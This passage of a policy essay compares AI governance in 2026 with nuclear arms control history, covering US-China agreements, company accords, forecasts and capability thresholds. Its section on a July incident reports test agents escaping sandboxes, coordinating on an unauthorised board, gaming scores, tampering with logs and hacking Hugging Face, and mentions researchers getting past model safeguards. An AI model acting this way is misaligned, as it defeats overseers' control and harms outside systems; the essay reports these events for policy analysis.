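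Private ownership is the difference most relevant to the Manhattan Project label. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that companies do most of the investing in AI and own most of the intellectual property, and thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI development. Tooze thinks the truly unprecedented feature of the present danger is that a technology with such consequences for world politics came out of the search engine and advertising business.

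Who owns the technology affects what a government could offer in negotiations. In 1946 the United States could propose to hand its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford to an international authority because it owned them. A president who made a similar offer for AI would be giving away the property of some of the country's richest companies. On the other hand, O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies do most of the development, because governments find it easier to regulate companies strictly than to regulate themselves. The commission's proposal would have made that kind of agreement harder by drawing the government further into building AI.

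Gibbons objects to how nuclear comparisons are steering AI policy, but finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Many Americans are uneasy about the president's power, and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. But the harm from a model comes later and less directly, when other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful technology to the public. Gibbons also argues for urgency, but of a kind that a race would undermine, because she wants to give the government more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

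Hatz's defence of learning from the differences between nuclear technology and AI applies well to inspection. If nuclear inspection worked because inspecting nuclear plants reveals little about the rest of an economy, the designers of an AI agreement know to look for something equally narrow to inspect. The defence does not cover officials who use the Manhattan Project as a slogan, since they are not looking for differences.

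Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND compared the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 with the NPT. By Hatz's account, they think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They infer that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, and that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

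The race the commission proposed clearly fails that test, and Chips for Peace would fail it too unless China could join on terms it had helped write. MAIM at least puts America and China in the same position, but by having each threaten the other's data centres. It also depends on both governments recognising the same point at which a project becomes too dangerous.

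## 2026: AI incidents and what governments did

No government had adopted any of these plans in full by the summer of 2026, when AI companies began to report that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Until then, American policy was mostly to leave AI alone. In March the White House told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body" for it, as Ferguson recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). In May Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models because he thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, under which the government asks some developers to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release, but developers can refuse.

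Ten days later the same government forced two of America's most capable models offline. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 18 days. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the danger.

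Rasser does not assume that the government was wrong about the danger, but objects that officials had no standard way to test such a claim and no milder remedy than an emergency export control. They acted within about a day, under a law that may not cover a foreigner typing questions into an American computer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, to test AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). OpenAI meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the others. The agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and together they spent several days hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two employees of METR,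 which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a contractor from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 agents coordinated in the hack itself, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

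The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score, which is less sinister than trying to escape for its own sake. It is still a bad sign that OpenAI's precautions failed when the agents were pursuing something as trivial as a test result. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and entered other people's systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident.

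OpenAI and the outside investigators all published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Forlini thought OpenAI had still left things out, but officials had an independent account about six weeks after the event. In 1946, by contrast, Groves would not even tell his American critics why he thought the Soviet Union was twenty years from a bomb.

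### Company heads ask for a slower pace

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down. He warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed. Within nine hours the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). They also wanted government-backed oversight, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

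Szilard spent two months in 1939 trying to get a handful of physicists to agree on something similar, but failed because the group in Paris would not join. The AI companies did reach an agreement, but it was much vaguer than a promise to withhold particular papers. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that it would be harder to put into practice. Each company still risked losing customers and investors if it slowed down and the others did not. On 29 September OpenAI introduced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and more independent.

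Trump at first blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September, and the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

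Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for handling serious AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name does not mean that either government thinks superintelligence in the usual sense has arrived. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel on 26 September and that they also promised faster work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

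Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which the American and Soviet governments agreed on in 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The agreement on the new channel came sooner, less than eleven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in can't be the only cause, though, because the September talks followed up a summit held in May, before it happened.

The channel's purpose is also less clear than it was in a nuclear crisis, when each leader knew what he needed to ask the other. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has explained which AI incidents would count or what each government would have to report. A government whose leading developer had lost control of its agents might be reluctant to tell its main rival, because the report would reveal how capable the agents were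 and how badly the developer had secured them.

The governments' motives were mixed too. Asia Times had reported beforehand that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. The Center for American Progress had urged both sides to discuss how to slow development, though it did not expect a treaty. The announced results set no limits on development.

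### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They accepted four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Developers should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
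- A team inside each company should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

This is how large companies already supervise their accounts, and it could catch the kind of carelessness that came to light in July. An outside auditor would be an improvement if companies let the auditor see enough. But the results go to the company's own board, whereas the IAEA reports violations to governments. The signatories have left common standards to later meetings, so for now an auditor can check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

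The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. The text leaves room for later laws. Mahmood (2026) suspects in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that the accord may give companies an excuse to cut enormous spending they would like to cut anyway. That is possible, but a company with that motive would still be slowing down.

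The same day, Altman announced that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks.

### Human control of weapons

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His second description of the promise is much narrower than the first. It covers only the launch of major operations, so it would leave out most of what drones and defensive weapons do in a war.

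Even the narrower promise goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans, and never AI, would decide on using nuclear weapons. That agreement took a year of what CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, calls "grinding diplomacy". Before the May summit, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicted that nuclear weapons would probably remain the only military field in which the two governments gave up the advantages of AI. The promise made in Shenzhen appears to have proved that prediction wrong on paper. Whether it did so in practice depends on checks that Bessent did not describe, and Maas's doubts about meaningful human control apply here too.

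Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. He also said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

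Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes agreements on AI in nuclear forces as more promising than most other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. This seems right, because a government has more reason of its own to keep software from starting a nuclear war than to give up AI that would help it win a conventional one.

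### Proposals from Congress, Beijing and the companies

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In March, by contrast, the White House had asked Congress not to create a new regulator and to bar state rules on developing AI.

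The three proposals, none of which is law, differ in how much they would demand. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

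In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in a Chinese outlet this authoritative, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards the danger as an American invention.

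On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody exceed a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

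An agreement like this needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and in the past it has usually meant a more capable model.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That can make a model much better at hacking, for instance, without making it much better at predicting text.

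Kaplan's objection is serious, and it resembles a broader one from NIPP (2026), a sceptical American think tank. NIPP argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, which does not suit a general-purpose technology that countries pursue by competing for chips, factories, talent and energy. With its proposal, OpenAI is trying to find something to count. It may have chosen the wrong thing, but a company that publishes its figures for a rival to dispute has gone further than American and Soviet scientists did in 1946.

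### Who took the matter up, and what anyone gave up

If urgency means attention from powerful people, the response in 2026 was as strong as any in nuclear history. Bohr met with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and ended up under investigation. In 2026 the leaders of the two main AI powers made agreements about AI at two meetings in eight weeks, and they were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The United States gave much of this work to its treasury secretary, who was also handling trade with China, so he had to divide his attention between AI safety, tariffs and chip sales.

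The governments gave up much less. The United States did not relax its chip controls or limit its developers in exchange for anything from China. China's clearest concession was the promise about military decisions, which the United States made too. The June order against Anthropic did restrain one company and its customers, but the government lifted it within weeks. In September the six companies accepted audits without penalties.

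In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs and nuclear factories eventually, although it gave up nothing that year. No government has made a comparable offer for AI. The nearest equivalent is a proposal from OpenAI that its competitors have not accepted.

### Whether America should widen its lead before negotiating

Chris McGuire, who ran American AI policy towards China under Biden, thinks these modest results were predictable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he estimates that American developers are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. China still hopes to overtake them, and each government cares more about leading than about safety. McGuire argues that countries have made bilateral treaties on strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or one had decided it could not win.

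The treaties of the 1970s fit this pattern well, since they set equal limits or preserved an overall balance. McGuire's example of a treaty with unequal cuts is the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford to keep competing. Unequal forces also stood in the way of the nuclear talks that Washington wanted with Beijing. In 2020 the United States had about 3,800 active warheads and China perhaps fewer than 300. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) thought a deal limited to nuclear weapons was effectively impossible, because China would insist on equality and the United States would refuse it.

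McGuire therefore wants America to tighten its export controls until China gives up hope of catching up. Before the May summit, McGuire estimated that America's lead could grow from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, because China would make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. Talks could continue meanwhile, but only about safety. For the one official AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

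This plan would take time even if it worked perfectly. If Chinese developers stopped making progress, an eight-month lead would take ten months to grow to eighteen. If they advanced at half the speed at which American developers had covered the same ground, it would take twenty months to reach an eighteen-month lead and thirty-two to reach a two-year lead. American developers would have to keep up their pace throughout, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's request to slow down or with a warning of danger on a timescale of months.

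A larger lead might also not persuade China. In 1946 the United States had the largest possible lead, since it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own. McGuire could fairly answer that Stalin expected to catch up, and that what matters is whether the weaker side has lost hope of doing so. But a government can't easily tell whether its rival has lost hope, and Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that tighter controls will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Hendrycks and his colleagues would add that a country losing hope might turn to sabotage.

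The Limited Test Ban of 1963 also fits poorly with McGuire's argument, because it imposed identical rules on two countries that were far from equal. McGuire's own earlier article instead attributes the treaty to the Cuban crisis, which had frightened both leaders. If so, fear made an agreement possible before equality did, and the next question is whether anything in AI could frighten governments as much.

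Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently, but conclude instead that America should threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Ferguson wants a rapid détente built on AI arms control. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues for narrower steps that need no balance of power, such as extending the promise of human control from nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. What happened in Shenzhen suggests such steps are possible, at least when neither side has to fall behind.

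### The NPT as a test of the parity claim

McGuire's rule covers only agreements between two countries, so the NPT does not strictly break it. But many people will take the claim that arms control requires equals as a general truth, and the NPT, with its unequal terms, is a very large exception. West Germany, Japan and Sweden had the means to build a bomb but accepted those terms. They had never really entered a nuclear race, so they had not lost one. In return, most got some mix of protection, technology and reassurance about their neighbours.

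So unequal countries can agree to limit a technology of the greatest military importance, provided that the weaker ones get enough in return and are not trying to come first. In AI, China is trying to come first. The countries whose position in the 1960s was most like China's today, such as India, stayed out of the NPT, and China joined only in 1992, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The treaty gives no reason to think that China would accept a permanent American lead, so it does not refute McGuire's narrower claim on this point.

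The NPT is a better model for what America and China might ask of everyone else. In 1968 Washington and Moscow worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries without first settling their rivalry. McGuire agrees that America and China share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. Neither would have to stop racing to agree on that, and America would not need a two-year lead to start discussing it.

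## Does the comparison hold for timing?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had taken up AI at the highest level but had given up little. The other two measures of urgency are how soon a formal proposal and a binding rule follow the warning. The table counts the nuclear intervals from the first test in July 1945. AI has no equivalent date, so its column starts in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. People still use that statement as a reference point. For example, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites it in arguing that the two rivals should work together.

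| Step | Nuclear weapons, from July 1945 | AI, from May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration by several governments | 4 months (America, Britain and Canada) | 5 months (Bletchley) |
| New body set up by the UN General Assembly | 6 months (Atomic Energy Commission) | 27 months (scientific panel) |
| Leading power's plan to put dangerous work under international control | 11 months (Baruch Plan) | None after 42 months |
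| Main rival catches up | 49 months (first Soviet bomb) | Chinese developers already within about a year, by McGuire's estimate |
| Treaty limiting tests, or the training of AI models | 18 years (Limited Test Ban) | None after 42 months |
| Treaty against the technology's spread | 23 years (NPT) | None after 42 months |

Governments have been much slower to offer a plan for AI than they were for the bomb. OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate eight days before the extinction statement, but no leading power has offered to put its own developers under one. Governments are not behind on treaties, though. In January 1949, forty-two months after the first nuclear test, the UN talks were at an impasse and nobody had signed anything binding.

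National rules came faster in both cases. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after the test. For AI, American states and the European Union acted before Congress did. METR's *Notes* lists a January 2026 guide for company staff that covers the provisions on frontier developers in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice.

The choice of May 2023 is debatable. The people who signed that statement were warning about something nobody had built, so it is more like Einstein's letter of 1939, almost seven years before the Baruch Plan, than like the first nuclear test. If the real warning was the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, governments have had only five months. On either view, governments are not late by nuclear standards, though those standards may be too slow for AI.

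### What a 49-month delay could mean

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted 49 months. An equal delay, counted from May 2023, would end in June 2027.

The growth in chip sales gives some idea of how much can change in that time. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the quarterly total would grow about 44-fold in 49 months, and would more than double in the 11 months between the first test and the Baruch Plan.

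Suppose negotiators defined a dangerous cluster of chips as one that used at least 1% of the new computing power added in a quarter, and wrote that amount into the rule as a fixed number. If they took 49 months to agree and never updated the number, the rule would cover any cluster that used at least about 1/4,400 of the computing power then being added each quarter. Far more companies could afford a cluster that size, so inspectors would have many more sites to visit. Nuclear negotiators in the 1960s had an easier time because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not shrink much during the talks.

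This calculation illustrates the effect of delay and is not a forecast of chip sales. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, says growth had already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Applied to the NPT's 23 years, the same arithmetic gives an increase of more than a billion-fold, which shows how little use it is for predicting the distant future. Also, 44 times as much computing power does not make AI 44 times as capable.

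### How fast AI is improving

In November 2026, OpenAI published more direct evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models. This loss measures a model's error in predicting text before the later training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

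There are less dramatic explanations. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then collected two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows a company catching up and need not continue. Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. Two broader indices of model capabilities show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the mismatch, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer output.

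A twofold acceleration is easier to defend than a sevenfold one. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed the acceleration to models trained to reason.

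### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

Faster AI progress has led some people to think less time is left. In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

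The argument rests heavily on mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research does not need much of either, because companies mostly want to know which of many possible changes makes training work better, and a machine can keep trying them and measuring the results. This seems a good reply for small improvements, but it is less convincing if progress also depends on experiments that need scarce chips.

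Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is sceptical for a related reason. A rapid take-off would require AI to keep finding better methods with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement would have to help produce the next for a long time before the improvements ran out. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years and gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

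Other estimates fall between these or are more alarming. In a simple model that METR published in February 2026, AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if developers do not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

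American experts in 1945 disagreed about as widely over when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The short estimate was right, but one case is no reason to believe the short forecasts for AI. It is more useful to compare the forecasts with the time that treaties take. If an AI treaty took as long as either nuclear one, counting from May 2023, it would arrive in 2041 (after 18 years) or 2046 (after 23). Both dates are later than Erdil's median, so even a relative sceptic should not want governments to keep to the nuclear timetable.

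### Whether governments need a Hiroshima

Many people expect governments to do nothing serious about AI until something terrible happens, and the nuclear case partly supports them. Hatz concludes from several historical studies that a new technology can briefly make ambitious plans politically possible, as the bomb did in 1946. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis helped make arms control possible in 1963. Without such an event, a pause in AI development now might lack public support, because voters would not understand why they were being asked to make sacrifices.

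But incidents much smaller than Hiroshima also prompted governments to act. Protests over fallout helped bring about the testing moratorium of 1958, which was a real sacrifice. India's nuclear test in 1974 brought the main nuclear suppliers together the following year. The channel between Washington and Beijing opened within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The difference seems to be in how much incidents can achieve and how fast. They have produced easy measures within months, but the moratorium took more than four years of visible contamination. A bigger shock would not necessarily do better. Hiroshima was an enormous shock, and it led to a plan that failed, secrecy laws, and calls for a preventive war.

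Waiting for a shock is also riskier with AI. After August 1945, only one government had the bomb, and it had time to decide what to do with it. Governments could not be sure of having that time if the first undeniable AI disaster were a system that had escaped its developers' control. They could still learn from a serious but limited accident, such as runaway agents shutting down a hospital network. Advocates of urgency should therefore want thorough public investigations of small incidents, because only these can provide a warning without intolerable harm.

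### Whether AI has anything like a first test

A country's first nuclear test provides a clear date for when it became a nuclear power. The NPT could therefore define a nuclear power as a country that had exploded a device before 1967, and few people disputed who qualified. AI improves by degrees, so governments will have no comparable event to mark the end of the uncertain period before AGI that worries Kreps.

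The best candidate for a natural threshold is the point at which AI can do AI research without people, because Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil all expect the speed of later progress to depend on it. But AI may reach that point gradually, with no clear moment of crossing. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic published it, and a company could reasonably count "leading" in several ways.

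Developers could instead choose a threshold, such as the perplexity limits OpenAI suggested. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for this, and even Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates Kaplan's warning about what loss leaves out by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Companies also split text into units in different ways, so one company's loss figures are hard to compare with another's. And as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer could use a limit to decide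 when to stop and check, but not to predict what the next model would be able to do.

Nuclear thresholds were more a matter of choice than they now appear. Israel is counted as a nuclear power although it has never acknowledged a test. As Daley observes, the negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection, though these could help a weapons programme just as much as the tests they banned. An AI agreement could likewise base its threshold on declared training runs, as long as the parties decided beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

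Daley's other condition, that detection come soon enough to be useful, is harder to meet. American instruments picked up Soviet atmospheric tests almost at once, and a country that had tested one bomb still needed years to build a large force. With AI, the time between exceeding a limit and gaining the advantage might be much shorter, which is a reason to set the first limit well below whatever level proves dangerous.

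### The risk of fixing the wrong rules

People who want to wait have a good example in AI's recent history. If governments had reacted to the 2023 warnings by capping pretraining loss at GPT-4's level, the cap would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed most of the important advances. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later with little improvement on that measure, as Mowshowitz observes, and nearly all OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The cap might even have sped up those advances by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning sooner.

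The planners of 1946 made a similar mistake by relying on denaturing. If Stalin had accepted their plan, countries would have built a world system based on this technique.

Early rules can also benefit the companies and countries that are ahead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's September warning seriously but cautions against using it as a pretext for entrenching American developers or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) have the opposite concern, that the United States will restrict itself. They stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why America and China are spending so much on it. Both objections would also apply to a late treaty, but it is harder to tell early on who will gain from a rule.

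The opposing argument is that delay also locks in choices. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, Arms Control Today, 2026) argues that frontier developers can now alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations, and that decisions about releasing a model directly affect the risks. It calls for governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before "today's choices become tomorrow's constraints".

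Nuclear history supports the case for acting early. The NPT had to accept the five countries that had already tested weapons, and only South Africa has ever given up bombs it built. Copied model weights would be even harder to take back. The Financial Times piece *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* concedes that China and Russia will probably refuse limits on military AI in the short run, but argues for starting talks now because peaceful stability took decades to establish after 1945.

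Neither side's examples support hastily adopting a permanent numerical limit. The 1946 plan required its Authority to keep redrawing the boundary between safe and dangerous work, so the Authority could have dropped denaturing. The wartime secrecy rules were supposed to be temporary, but they had no such provision and have lasted eighty years. An early limit on AI should expire unless governments renew it, and should use several measures so that a company cannot avoid it by changing how it trains its models.

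Much of the useful early work involves no limits on AI. Engineers can develop tamper-proof records of chip use, and officials can agree on which incidents to report, without knowing whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right. Both agree that the world needs a plan and that America should stop antagonising China if it may one day want a treaty. In 1958, experts in Geneva studied how to detect nuclear tests before their governments had agreed to ban any. By the time Khrushchev accepted a limited ban five years later, the negotiators knew which tests they could detect without inspectors.

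## Does the comparison hold for stakes?

People who compare the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons may mean how many people each could kill, whether either could kill everyone, or how much power each gives the country that leads. The comparison is better for some of these than for others. Nuclear weapons could kill millions of people in an afternoon, but few experts expect them to cause human extinction. AI has caused no disaster on that scale, but many of the people most worried about it fear that it could cause extinction. The 2023 statement that set AI beside nuclear war was about extinction, and nuclear war is a weaker comparison for that than for mass death.

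### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Physicists once asked whether a single atomic explosion could end life on Earth. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested to a small group in Berkeley that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy released made more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread around the world. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely".

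Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in 1946 in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose by giving off X-rays. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, and the reaction dies out if this factor is above one. Even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it stayed above one at every temperature, though it fell to about 1.6 at the hottest they considered, over 100 billion degrees. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) says that a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees.

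The report came a year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke think physicists could not yet rule out ignition in July 1945, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure this, and the results showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller had assumed.

The claim that the scientists accepted a "three in a million" chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article as saying that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely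 misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. He was right about the physics, though by then he had measurements that nobody had in 1945. Bethe (1946) had been more patient with the public's worries, calling them "very well taken".

The disputed number now appears in arguments about AI. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students asked AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Asking a company for its estimate before it builds such an AI is reasonable, but Bethe knew which quantities to compare, and nobody has an equivalent equation for AI.

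### Nuclear winter

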